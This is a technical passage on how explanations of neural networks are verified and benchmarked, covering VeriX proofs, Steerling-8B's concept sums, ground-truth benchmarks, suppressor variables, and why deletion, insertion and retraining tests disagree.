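A different kind of proof concerns the decision instead of the score. A set of features explains a decision in this sense if keeping them fixed guarantees the same decision, whatever the other features do within a stated range. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VERIX*, write the requirement for a set A, with B as the remaining features, as

$$x'_A=x_A\ \text{ and }\ \lVert x'_B-x_B\rVert\le\varepsilon\quad\Rightarrow\quad f(x')=f(x)$$

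where f is the predicted label and ε is the largest change allowed. There are infinitely many such changes, so testing examples cannot establish the guarantee. VeriX uses a verification program called Marabou, which either proves that no allowed change alters the decision or returns one that does.

VeriX starts with an empty explanation and an empty list of irrelevant features, and goes through the features one at a time:

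1. It lets the current feature and all those on the irrelevant list vary by up to ε, while the rest stay fixed.
2. It asks Marabou whether the decision could change.
3. If Marabou proves that it can't, the current feature joins the irrelevant list.
4. Otherwise the feature joins the explanation, and VeriX saves the altered input that changed the decision.

In an example with nine features, the first three can vary together without changing the decision, so they are irrelevant. Letting the fourth vary as well could change the decision, so the explanation includes it. The same is true of the fifth and eighth, which makes the final explanation features 4, 5 and 8. Removing any of these would lose the guarantee that the decision stays the same, but a different, smaller set might also work. Finding the smallest possible set usually takes too much computation for large networks or inputs.

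The order in which VeriX checks the features can change the explanation. If both of the alarm's switches are on and VeriX checks switch 1 first, it finds that switch 1 can vary because switch 2 keeps the alarm sounding. Switch 2 then has to stay fixed, so the explanation is "switch 2 is on". Checking switch 2 first gives "switch 1 is on". Both explanations are correct, but each omits a switch that plays the same role as the one it includes.

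Wu and colleagues start by checking the pixels whose removal or inversion affects the score least, which they hope are irrelevant. The table compares this order with a random one on networks for handwritten digits and traffic signs. It also includes LIME and an earlier method called Anchors, which looks for image patches that are almost enough to determine the decision.

| Method | Digits: pixels in explanation | Digits: seconds | Signs: pixels in explanation | Signs: seconds |
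|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX, least sensitive pixels first | 181 | 175 | 357 | 854 |
| VeriX, random order | 294 | 157 | 384 | 814 |
| Anchors | 495 | 13 | 558 | 26 |
| LIME | 433 | 9 | 453 | 8 |

Smaller explanations are easier to read, but larger ones have the same guarantee, so size is no evidence that one explanation is truer than another. Wu and colleagues, following a reviewer, nevertheless suggest that size could be a rough guide to which explanation is more trustworthy.

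The VeriX paper also reports that VeriX's explanations are 100% robust, whereas only 37 of 100 Anchors explanations for digits and 15 of 100 for signs held under 1,000 alterations. The comparison is uneven because the Anchors explanations were tested with other pictures in the background, while VeriX's guarantee covered changes of at most 5% for digits and 0.5% for signs.

The proof behind an explanation of this kind covers only changes up to a chosen size. For one picture of a zero, no change of up to 1% could alter the decision, so every pixel counted as irrelevant and the explanation was empty. With the same 1% limit, VeriX could leave out the watermark that the horse-recognising network relies on if fading it by 1% doesn't change the answer, even though removing it completely would.

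VeriX can pick out black background pixels if it lets pixel values vary over a large enough range, whereas integrated gradients with a black baseline cannot. VeriX's explanation of a handwritten 2 includes some of these pixels, because turning them white could make the digit look like a 0 or a 3.

### The dispute with SHAP, and the cost of proof

VeriX builds on work by Joao Marques-Silva and co-authors, who have used guarantees of this kind to argue that SHAP scores can mislead. In the alarm example from the section on axioms, a switch irrelevant to the decision still got a non-zero Shapley value.

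But a feature can be irrelevant to a decision and still change the score behind it. Suppose the two-feature network answers "yes" whenever its output exceeds 0.4. With feature 1 present, the output is either 0.5 or 0.9, so the answer is "yes" with or without feature 2. Feature 2 still raises the score from 0.5 to 0.9, and its Shapley value of 0.3 reflects such effects. A rejected loan applicant would therefore be wrong to treat a Shapley value as a guarantee about the decision, and a developer would be wrong to take "irrelevant" to mean that the network ignores the feature.

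Proofs are slow because VeriX runs Marabou once for every feature, and each check is an NP-complete problem, for which no fast general method is known. The digit network in the table had only two hidden layers of ten units. With a small convolutional network for traffic signs and changes of up to 3%, each explanation took an average of 12,935 seconds, about three and a half hours.

Wu and colleagues applied VeriX to larger networks by using a faster check that sometimes returns "unknown". When it does, VeriX keeps the feature in the explanation, so the guarantee still holds but the explanation may be larger than necessary. On the digit network from the table, the average explanation grew from 181 to 331 pixels. The faster check worked on a traffic-sign network with 106,416 ReLUs, where an explanation took nearly two and a half hours.

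*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) instead replaces an ordinary network with one that is easier to check. It detects the most important interactions between features in the original network, then trains a new model that is a sum of small networks, each using only a few features. On two medical tables, for diabetes and heart disease, it found an exact explanation for every test case, in about a minute on average. The new models were slightly less accurate than the originals, at 73% against 75% for diabetes and 84% against 87% for heart disease. The guarantee applies only to the new model, not to the original network.

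### Training a network to fit its explanations

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that explaining an ordinary network afterwards cannot guarantee faithfulness, because nothing in its training made the explanation valid. They work at the company Guide Labs, which trained an eight-billion-parameter language model called Steerling-8B to support its own explanations. They call an attribution faithful, for a given set of interventions on the model, if it meets two conditions:

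- **Agreement:** the attribution predicts the effect of each intervention to within a tolerance ξ.
- **Validity:** the model has been trained on the altered states that the interventions produce.

If Δℓ is the observed change in the score of an output word and Δℓ̂ is the change that the attribution predicts, agreement requires

$$|\Delta\ell-\widehat{\Delta\ell}|\le\xi$$

By this standard, gradient maps fail on agreement because they measure the effects of tiny input changes, while users usually want to know what happens when a word is removed. SHAP fails on validity if it fills gaps with values that did not appear in training. The same objection applies to Harsanyi interactions, which are computed entirely from masked inputs. Zhang's group considers masking reasonable because objects in real pictures are often partly hidden, but a patch of baseline colour is not a natural obstruction.

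Most language models are trained to predict the next word, but Steerling-8B is trained to fill in words hidden behind a special mask symbol, which replaces every kind of word during training. Madsen and colleagues use this mask as the baseline for integrated gradients. The model has learned to treat the mask as a missing word, which is usually not true of a black image or a vector of zeros. But integrated gradients also evaluates the model on mixtures of the mask and the real word. Training uses only one or the other, so it does not obviously make these mixtures valid inputs.

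Whether an explanation agrees with the network depends on which interventions are tested. In the two-feature network, removing feature 1 lowers the output by 0.6, removing feature 2 lowers it by 0.4, and removing both lowers it by 0.8. The separate drops add up to 1.0, so no pair of scores can predict all three changes by addition. An attribution that scores single words can therefore correctly predict the effect of removing any one word and still be wrong about removing two.

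### Exact sums of concepts

Steerling-8B has a stronger guarantee for concepts, meaning topics or styles that a person would recognise. Guide Labs used other language models to label more than a trillion words and word fragments of training text with over 33,000 concepts. Just before the output layer, Steerling-8B splits its internal state into known concepts, unknown concepts that it found by itself, and a remainder. The output layer is linear, so the score of a word is an exact sum:

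$$\ell_y=\hat{k}^{\top}W_y+\hat{u}^{\top}W_y+\epsilon^{\top}W_y$$

The terms are what the known concepts, the unknown concepts and the remainder each contribute to the score of word y. W_y contains the output layer's weights for that word. If "sports" contributes 2 to a score of 5, halving its strength at this point while keeping everything else fixed lowers the score by exactly 1. The tolerance ξ is zero.

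The sum is exact partly by definition, because the remainder is whatever the concepts leave unexplained. Even a model with useless concepts would have an exact sum, with nearly all of the score in the remainder. Madsen and colleagues therefore add further requirements, including that the concepts account for a minimum share of the prediction, and they penalize large remainders in training. Their measure of this share counts unknown concepts as well as known ones, so a high value doesn't mean a person can read most of the explanation.

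The names of concepts can also mislead. Madsen and colleagues warn that a concept labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender. The sum would still correctly predict the effect of changing the concept, but a reader would misunderstand why. In one of their examples, subtracting a concept for academic and commercial publishing made unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely. They solved this by lowering only the scores of words that fit the concept.

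Madsen and colleagues tested whether such constraints make models less capable, as many researchers expect, by training models with and without concepts across a thousandfold range of computing power. The concepts made the models slightly less capable, and the difference did not grow with scale. Their four interpretability measures also improved in larger training runs. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average benchmark results of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

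These are the company's own results. The four measures test whether the model detects the right concepts, keeps known and unknown ones separate, uses them for its predictions and links them to fitting words. None tests whether removing an input word has the effect that its attribution predicts.

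## Can tests with a known right answer settle it?

None of these guarantees shows whether an attribution map of an ordinary network is right. But researchers can construct cases in which they know the right answer, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with their snow detector. Benchmark designers do this systematically. They build an answer into the data or the network, run several explanation methods and score how well each one recovers that answer.

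### Right about the data or right about the network

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes ground truth about the data from ground truth about the network. The first is the set of features responsible for the label. The second is the set of features that influence the network's output, even if it relies on the wrong ones. For the network that recognises horses by a photographer's watermark, the first is the horse and the second is the watermark.

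Many benchmarks use data in which the part of each input that determines the label is known, and they assume the network relies on that part. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), for example, describes a test for Grad-CAM and related methods that places circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. Some shapes are very small, which makes the test hard for methods that produce coarse maps. Because the background has no relation to the label, the test treats a map as correct if it covers the shape and nothing else. This is reasonable, but a network could tell a square from a circle by one corner, and a map that marked only that corner would score lower even though it showed what the network used.

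In 2019, Zhang and colleagues raised a more general objection to benchmarks in which researchers paste an irrelevant object into each picture and expect it to get no attribution. That expectation is right only if the network has not learned to use the object. If a researcher pastes dogs into photographs of rooms and more of them happen to land in kitchens, the network may learn to associate dogs with kitchens. An accurate map would then give the dog some credit and fail the test, while a map that wrongly ignored the dog would pass.

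One of the benchmarks they criticize, from *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), partly avoids this problem by comparing the maps of pairs of networks. The pictures show objects pasted onto unrelated scenes, so one network can learn to name the object and the other to name the scene. The test needs only the weaker assumption that the pasted object matters more to the first network than to the second.

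Experimental evidence also supports the objection. In *AttributionLab*, a different research group (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) trained a network on pictures with relevant objects both in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training data but used only the objects at the edge. A benchmark that required attributions to both sets of objects would have penalized a correct map.

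Researchers can design a test so that only the planted feature predicts the label. If they assign labels at random and then add a mark to every picture labelled 1, a network that beats guessing on new pictures must be using at least part of the mark. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) also modified datasets to create a known answer, and found faults in all three kinds of explanation they tested, including saliency maps and attention.

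### Measuring what the network uses

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoid assuming what the network learned by measuring it. They build on FunnyBirds, a 2023 collection of computer-generated birds by Hesse and colleagues. Each bird has a beak, eyes, feet, a tail, wings and a body, and the combination of parts determines its species. To find out how much the wings matter, a program redraws the bird without wings and shows the background behind them. The importance of part j is the resulting change in the output:

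$$g_j=f(x)-f(x\setminus S_j)$$

Here S_j is the set of pixels in the part. Removing parts from ordinary photographs would produce pictures unlike any the network was trained on, but the FunnyBirds training data include birds with missing parts. The test still works when the network gets the species wrong, because the right answer describes the network's behaviour, not the bird.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended this design from colour pictures to three other kinds of data. They reduced the birds to black-and-white silhouettes and turned the outline of each silhouette into a time series by recording its distance from a central point. They also made a table with three numerical features, each ranging from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. For the table, a feature's importance is the change in the network's output when the feature drops by one step.

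Their main score measures how much a method's map overlaps with the measured answer, where 1 is a perfect match. These are the averages for five of the nine methods they tested. RISE hides random parts of the input and records how the output changes.

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.38 | not tested | 0.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.38 | not tested | 0.64 |
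| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | not tested |

No method did well on all the data it was tested on. The ranking also depended on the measure used to compare the maps. LIME had the lowest overlap on silhouettes but came first, at 0.93, on a measure of how well a map separates relevant pixels from randomly chosen ones. The gradient map scored 0.50 on that measure, the same as a random map. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME's patches separate the bird from the background, although LIME gives the wrong amounts of credit to the parts of the bird. So even with a known answer, someone has to decide which kinds of error matter most.

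The gradient's score of 0.98 on the table is less impressive than it looks, because the test measures the change in output after a step of 0.01, which is almost the definition of a derivative. Integrated gradients instead measures the change from a baseline of zero. In the one-input network that Sundararajan and colleagues used to show that the gradient fails, lowering x by 0.01 from x = 2 leaves the output at 1. This test would therefore score the gradient's answer of 0 as right and the integrated gradients answer of 1 as wrong.

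Removing one bird part at a time also assumes a particular definition of importance. Suppose a network can recognise a species from either its beak or its tail alone. Removing just one changes nothing, so both get an importance of zero. The Shapley value would divide the credit between them. The measurements are correct in both cases, but they measure a particular property of the network, and a method that measures a different property can lose points without making a mistake.

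### Networks built by hand

Another way to know what a network uses is to set its weights by hand. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) pairs small hand-built networks with artificial data, much as programmers write unit tests for single functions. Each network has one behaviour that an explanation method could get wrong. In one, some features cancel the effect of others, as when a recent dose of a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature uninformative. In another, certain features add the same amount to every class's score. This leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so an explanation should give those features no credit.

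These tests can catch programming errors. Lee and colleagues report that theirs revealed a discrepancy in how a popular software library implements a method. But some of the expected answers depend on a choice of baseline. In one test, a feature's value of zero is informative, like a heart rate of zero, so Lee and colleagues expect it to get a non-zero attribution. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives it an attribution of zero, which is correct if the question is how the output differs from the output at zero.

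The networks in *AttributionLab* are larger. One has 17 layers and about 675,000 weights, all set by hand, and reports which of several colours covers the most pixels in a picture. Its basic component recognises a single whole number N, using only sums and ReLUs:

$$I_{>i}(x)=\text{ReLU}\bigl(\text{ReLU}(x-i)-\text{ReLU}(x-i-1)\bigr)$$

$$I_N(x)=\text{ReLU}\bigl(I_{>N-1}(x)-I_{>N}(x)\bigr)$$

For whole numbers, the first formula gives 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. The second therefore gives 1 only if x is greater than N − 1 but not greater than N, so x must equal N. A colour consists of three such numbers, for red, green and blue. The network adds the outputs of three detectors, subtracts 2 and applies a ReLU, so the result is 1 only if all three numbers match. It then counts the matching pixels of each colour.

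Every pixel of a given colour therefore has the same effect, so the correct map is known, including the sign of each attribution. DeepSHAP found the right pixels but gave some of them positive and others negative attributions, even when they were close together and had similar colours. Unexpected behaviour by the network cannot explain this error.

*AttributionLab* defines a method as faithful across a class of networks if its score M is at least some threshold γ for every network f in the class. Such an error therefore disproves faithfulness across the class if it brings the score below γ on even one network, but a high score on one network does not show that the method would score well on the others. Results on a hand-built network may also not carry over to trained ones, so *AttributionLab* presents the test as a sanity check and not as a ranking of methods.

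Researchers who study the internal workings of networks create known answers in similar ways. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), some translate a simple program directly into a network's weights. Others train a network so that it must follow an explanation chosen in advance, which gives a known answer for a conventional network with learned weights.

### An earlier attempt with questions about pictures

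Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) tried to limit what a trained network could use by controlling the task. For *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, they generated 10,000 scenes of geometric objects on a plain grey surface, along with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The answer to each simple question depends on one object, and a map's score is the share of its total attribution that falls on that object. The correct map for a picture changes with the question, so a method that only traced outlines would fail.

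The network answered 98% of the simple questions correctly. On those answers, LRP scored 0.85, integrated gradients 0.71 and the gradient map 0.49. When Arras and colleagues counted only questions about objects that covered more than 1,000 pixels, the gradient map's score rose to 0.82, so the score depends on the size of the objects as well as on the method.

They also used the benchmark to choose the best settings for each method. Integrated gradients got its 0.71 with the average colour as the baseline, but only 0.27 with the black baseline that Sundararajan and colleagues suggest. Someone explaining an ordinary network has no known right answers to guide the choice of baseline.

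Arras and colleagues tried to check that the network uses the intended object. An object's colour can be seen only on the object, so they repeated the test with only questions about colour. The scores of the three best methods rose by no more than 0.02, and they concluded that the network relies on the object whatever the question. But this evidence comes from the explanation methods under test. The scores would also have barely changed if the methods highlighted the named object for some reason unrelated to the network's decision. Removing the objects one by one, as in FunnyBirds, would have tested the network directly.

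### Features that only cancel noise

Haufe and colleagues think an explanation needs to be right about the data as well, because people use explanations to learn about diseases, confounding and possible treatments. They argue that popular methods fail at this even when the model is simple, perfectly accurate and completely known. Their examples involve suppressor variables, features that have no relation to the label but help a model by cancelling noise in another feature.

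Their simplest example has a label Y and a second quantity X₂ that is independent of it. The other feature is a measurement that mixes the two, X₁ = Y − X₂. The best model adds the features, since X₁ + X₂ = Y − X₂ + X₂ = Y. It gives each of them a weight of 1 and makes no errors. Suppose Y and X₂ are each equally likely to be 1 or −1:

| Y | X₂ | X₁ = Y − X₂ | Model output, X₁ + X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
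| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

With only X₂, the best possible accuracy in predicting Y is 50%, because Y is 1 in half the cases whatever X₂ is. With only X₁, it is 75%, because X₁ determines Y when it is 2 or −2 but not when it is 0. With both features, it is 100%.

Haufe and colleagues test methods against the statistical association property. A method has this property if it gives importance only to features that are statistically associated with the label:

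$$e_j\ \text{indicates importance}\ \Rightarrow\ X_j\not\perp Y$$

The e_j is the attribution to feature j, and the crossed-out symbol means "is not independent of". In the example, any credit to X₂ breaks the rule. In the first row of the table, where X₁ is 0 and X₂ is 1, the methods give these attributions:

| Method | X₁ | X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0 | 1 |
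| SHAP, interventional | 0 | 1 |
| SHAP, conditional | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pattern | 1 | 0 |

Integrated gradients and interventional SHAP give all the credit to the feature unrelated to the label. Haufe and colleagues' list of methods that break the rule also includes LIME, LRP, partial dependence plots (the average output for each value of a feature), permutation importance (the loss of accuracy when a feature's values are shuffled) and counterfactual explanations (small input changes that would alter the decision). Pixel flipping, a common way of scoring explanations by removing features, is also on the list.

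Pattern, the exception in the table, calculates the covariance between each feature and the model's output, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. The output here equals Y, and X₂ is independent of Y, so X₂'s covariance with the output is zero.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for a noisier version. X₁ is the label plus noise with standard deviation s₁, and X₂ is pure noise with standard deviation s₂. The two noises have a correlation of c. The weights of the best linear model then have the ratio

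$$\frac{w_2}{w_1}=-c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

With c = 0.8, s₁² = 0.8 and s₂² = 0.5, the ratio is about −1.01, so the suppressor gets slightly more weight than the only informative feature. With other values it can get more than twice as much. Keeping only the top-ranked features therefore doesn't solve the problem.

Besides Pattern, a few methods gave the suppressor exactly zero in this version. One of them, FIRM, measures how much the average output varies with the value of a feature. All of these methods use the statistics of the training data. A method that looks only at the model can't identify a suppressor, because the model could have the same weights when both features are informative. For example, if X₁ and X₂ were two independent measurements of the label, a model might also give each a weight of 1.

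### Is it wrong to report X₂?

Someone who wants to know what the model computes can reply that crediting X₂ is correct, because the model adds X₂ to X₁ and would make mistakes without it. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues take this view when they define the right answer as whatever influences the network's prediction.

The disagreement is mostly about which question an explanation should answer. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) defines one set of features that influence the model and another of features statistically related to the label. In the example, the first set contains X₁ and X₂, and the second contains only X₁. An engineer who deleted X₂ because it wasn't in the second set would damage the model, while a doctor who treated X₂ because it was in the first set would not affect the disease. *True to the Model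 or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion about the two versions of SHAP. In its examples, one version suited credit risk and the other suited biological discovery.

If objectiveness means reflecting what the network does, an explanation can violate the statistical association property and still be objective. But Haufe and colleagues also question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. The formula here depends on X₂, even though its predictions don't vary with X₂ in the world. If someone raises X₂ by 1 in the spreadsheet and leaves X₁ alone, the output rises by 1. If X₂ rises by 1 in the world, X₁ falls by 1 because it contains −X₂, and the output stays the same.

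This matters for fairness audits. Suppose an employment test underestimates women's ability by a fixed amount, and a hiring model uses the applicant's sex to correct for this. An attribution map that highlights sex looks like evidence of discrimination. The model does use sex, but removing that feature would bring back the bias. Similarly, *Feature salience* (2026) points out that a watermark could get a high attribution purely as a suppressor, and that attributions alone can't distinguish this from a shortcut. In the horse example, the bright corner would justify investigating the watermark but would not show that the watermark reveals the label.

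A weakness of the statistical association property is that it considers one feature at a time. In the earlier example of a model that outputs yes when exactly one of two switches is on, neither switch predicts the answer on its own. A method with the property may therefore not credit either switch, although together they determine the answer. *cc-Shapley* (2026) makes the same criticism of single-feature measures. Haufe and colleagues say that various authors hope explanations could reveal unknown associations, such as a complex interaction of genes related to a disease, but argue that current methods can't do this reliably. Their own rule, however, could also exclude a gene that has an effect only in combination with others.

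Some newer methods are designed to be right about the data. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) introduces PatternLocal, which converts the weights of a simple local model, such as LIME's, into something like Pattern's covariances. After extensive tuning, it consistently outperformed other methods on a benchmark of non-linear tasks and attributed less importance to suppressors. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) goes further and estimates attributions from the data and the model's predictions without running the model, so it cannot check what the model would do with a different input.

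### From built cases to real networks

A failure on a constructed example supports a limited but useful conclusion. Linear models are a simple special case of neural networks, so the example with X₁ and X₂ refutes any claim that high attribution always means a relation to the label. This is true however rare suppressors are, though their frequency determines how often users will be misled. Haufe and colleagues say that suppressors occur widely in real data, with lighting and weather as possible examples in photographs. But real suppressors are rarely completely unrelated to the label, and Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues admit that the correct importance of a feature weakly related to the label is unclear.

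A method's success on one task carries over less well to others. The gradient map was nearly perfect on Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' table of three features, but on silhouettes it was, by one measure, no better than a random map. If success doesn't carry over between artificial tasks, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to a network trained on medical scans. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues therefore recommend using such benchmarks alongside tests on real applications.

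More realistic benchmarks would narrow the gap. Haufe and colleagues treat testing against known answers as one step in a longer development process, and they mention a study that added artificial lesions to real brain scans. But realism makes it harder to control what the network learns. A network trained on such scans might detect the edge where the artificial lesion meets real tissue, or a difference between the scans that the designers did not notice. The designers know where they put the lesion but would still have to test whether the network uses it.

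## Why do tests that remove features disagree?

The most direct way to find out whether a network uses a feature of its input, such as an artificial lesion, is to remove it and run the network again. Researchers test explanations of ordinary networks on the same principle. If an explanation ranks some pixels or words above the rest, removing them should change the output more than removing others would. Researchers can run these perturbation tests without already knowing which features the network uses, but two tests can give their best scores to opposite explanations of the same decision.

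### The common tests

A deletion test removes features one after another, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and records the network's score for the predicted class after each step. The result is the area under the curve of these scores. A small area is good because it means that the score fell early. An insertion test starts with an empty input and restores the highest-ranked features first, so a large area is good. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, define the area under an insertion curve for d features essentially as

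$$\text{AUC}_{\text{ins}}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}s\bigl(x^{S_i}\bigr)$$

Here $S_i$ contains the i highest-ranked features, $x^{S_i}$ is the input with only those features present, and s is the score. For images, deletion usually sets pixels to zero, while insertion starts from a blurred copy of the picture.

The full curve for a 224-by-224-pixel picture has 50,176 points, and each one requires running the network once. Møller and colleagues prove that a random sample of points is enough to estimate the area under the curve well. If scores lie between 0 and 1, their bound implies that about 740 points bring the estimate within 0.05 of the true area with 95% probability.

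Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which DeYoung and colleagues introduced for text, test a set of highlighted words, R, in a single step:

$$\text{COMP}(R)=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R})\qquad \text{SUFF}(R)=s(x)-s(x^{R})$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the score when the words in R are deleted, and it should be large. Sufficiency is the drop when only those words remain, and it should be small. An explanation does well on comprehensiveness if it identifies evidence that the network can't replace, and on sufficiency if the evidence it identifies is enough by itself.

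Infidelity, from Yeh and colleagues, tests the attributions as numbers:

$$\text{INFD}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top}I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

The vector I is a random change to the input, drawn from a distribution the researcher chooses, and φ is the list of attributions. The product φᵀI is the predicted drop in the score, and the square brackets contain the actual drop. Lower infidelity is better because it means the predicted drops are closer to the actual ones.

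Deletion and insertion tests use only how the features are ranked, so they can't detect the errors of proportion that Zhang and colleagues' numerical definition of objectiveness rules out.

### A reversal with three words

Suppose a classifier reads the review "Terrific, well made" and gives it a score of 0.9 for "positive". One explanation method highlights only "terrific", and another highlights only "well".

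| Word | Score with only this word | Sufficiency (loss) | Score without this word | Comprehensiveness (drop) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| terrific | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| well | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| made | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

"Terrific" scores better on sufficiency, because keeping only that word lowers the classifier's score by 0.3, compared with 0.5 for "well". "Well" scores better on comprehensiveness, because deleting it lowers the score by 0.3, compared with 0.1 for "terrific". Both results are correct. The classifier can reach a high score from either "terrific" alone or "well made", so deleting "terrific" has little effect, while deleting "well" breaks up the phrase.

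The insertion and deletion curves also give different best rankings. If the score with no words is 0.1, the best ranking for insertion is "terrific", "well", "made", with an average score of 0.73. The best ranking for deletion puts "well" first and "terrific" second, with an average of 0.30. Swapping the first two words of either ranking worsens its result on its own test.

Even infidelity alone can favor different attributions depending on which random changes it uses. If the changes remove one word at a time, attributions of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 predict every drop exactly, so infidelity is zero and "well" ranks first. If the changes remove two words at a time, the attributions with zero infidelity are 0.45, 0.25 and 0.05, and "terrific" ranks first. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore treats each distribution of changes as defining a different metric.

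Møller and colleagues identify a condition under which a single ranking selects the best features at every set size: the best set of each size must contain the best set one size smaller. The review does not meet this condition, because the best single word is "terrific" but the best pair is "well made". If each word simply added a fixed amount to the score, ranking the words by those amounts would give the best result on all of these tests. A single ranking can fail when features work together or stand in for one another, as many do in deep networks.

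Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four features and compare three explanations of one of its decisions. One explanation does best on infidelity, another on sufficiency and the third on comprehensiveness. Restoring a feature never lowers the model's score, so the disagreement doesn't depend on erratic behaviour by the model. The researchers argue that the tests check different claims about the model, so better measurement would not make them agree.

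### Inputs unlike any in the training data

A review containing only the word "well" is unusual, so its score of 0.4 may partly reflect how the classifier handles unfamiliar inputs. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) raises the same objection to deletion and insertion tests in general.

Tests that remove features can rank attribution methods differently depending on the baseline, meaning the values that replace the removed features. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran deletion tests on more than 15 attribution methods for a ResNet-50 image classifier. They replaced the deleted pixels with zeros, averages, noise, shuffled pixels and other baselines, and the ranking of the methods changed with the baseline.

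Tests that remove features can disagree even for linear models. For example, the model f(x) = −3x₁ − x₂ has a score of 8 at the input (−1, −5). Setting x₁ to zero lowers the score by 3, and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 5. A deletion test with a baseline of zero therefore favours methods that rank x₂ first, such as gradient times input and integrated gradients. If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to one feature at a time, the same model's score drops by an average of 1.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, so the test favours the gradient map, which ranks x₁ first.

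Insertion gave much more stable rankings across baselines than deletion, but this may not be an advantage. Picard and colleagues measured how unusual each altered picture was by its distance from the nearest ordinary picture in the network's internal representation. In insertion tests, 80% of the score came from highly unusual pictures, while in deletion tests 80% came from fairly normal ones. An insertion test begins with a picture that is all baseline, so the methods that score best are those that make the picture look normal again in the fewest steps. This may be why the rankings agree across baselines.

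A good baseline would remove information without making the picture unusual. None of the baselines that Picard and colleagues tested did both. With most of them, the network confidently named a class even when the baseline filled the whole picture, so the "empty" picture still contained evidence. Picard and colleagues propose generating a baseline for each network that brings the activity in its second-to-last layer to zero. By their measures, this balances the two requirements better, but "absent" then means something different for each network.

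In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) chose baselines by experiment for networks that read scanned documents. They replaced between 10% and 80% of the words and image patches at random with each baseline, and kept the one that hurt the network's performance least. They reasoned that every baseline removes information, so a larger drop in performance probably comes from unfamiliar inputs. But a baseline can also have little effect on performance because it removes little information. Picard and colleagues found that more natural-looking baselines did remove less information.

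A special mask symbol was the text baseline that did the least harm to LayoutLMv3, one of these networks. Its pre-training had included masked text, so this result fits Madsen and colleagues' condition that a test should use only alterations that appeared in the model's training.

Another option is to remove nothing. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) uses "sufficiency" in a different sense. If a network labels a landscape "savannah" and the explanation is "contains a zebra", sufficiency is how often the network gives the same label to other real pictures with zebras. All the inputs are natural, but the result depends on which pictures occur in practice. It's also unclear how to apply this measure to an attribution map, since a grid of numbers doesn't specify which other pictures it covers.

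For maps, Dasgupta and colleagues use a second measure, consistency, which tests whether inputs with the same explanation get the same label. SHAP scores perfectly because its attributions add up to the output minus a constant, so inputs with identical attributions must have identical outputs. An "explanation" that only repeated the output would score perfectly for the same reason.

### Retraining after removal

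In 2019 Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which lets a network get used to the gaps. It has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test picture.
2. Replace a fixed share of each picture's highest-ranked pixels with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new network on the altered pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures.

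A large fall in accuracy counts in favour of the explanation method. The network has been trained on images with gaps, so the fall can't be due to the gaps being unfamiliar. The test requires a new network for every combination of method and share of pixels removed. Comparing nine methods at five shares takes 45 networks, even without repeating the training to average out chance.

The more serious objection is that the new network isn't the one that needed explaining. In the example of the horse pictures with a photographer's watermark, a correct map for the original network highlights the watermark, so ROAR erases it from every picture. The new network then learns to recognise the horses themselves and stays accurate, so the correct map fails the test. ROAR measures how much information about the label was in the removed pixels but not in the remaining ones. This is a property of the data,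 and it may not match what the original network used.

The shape of the removed region can also reveal what the image shows. If a map outlines a horse and the test greys out those pixels, the new network can learn to recognise the horse-shaped hole. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found that this shape strongly affects the results of pixel tests. Their alternative, ROAD (Remove and Debias), fills each gap with values estimated from the surrounding pixels plus some noise, which makes the shape harder to detect. ROAD tests the original network without retraining it, which saves up to 99% of the computation. Rong and colleagues also report that different test procedures agree more often when they use ROAD.

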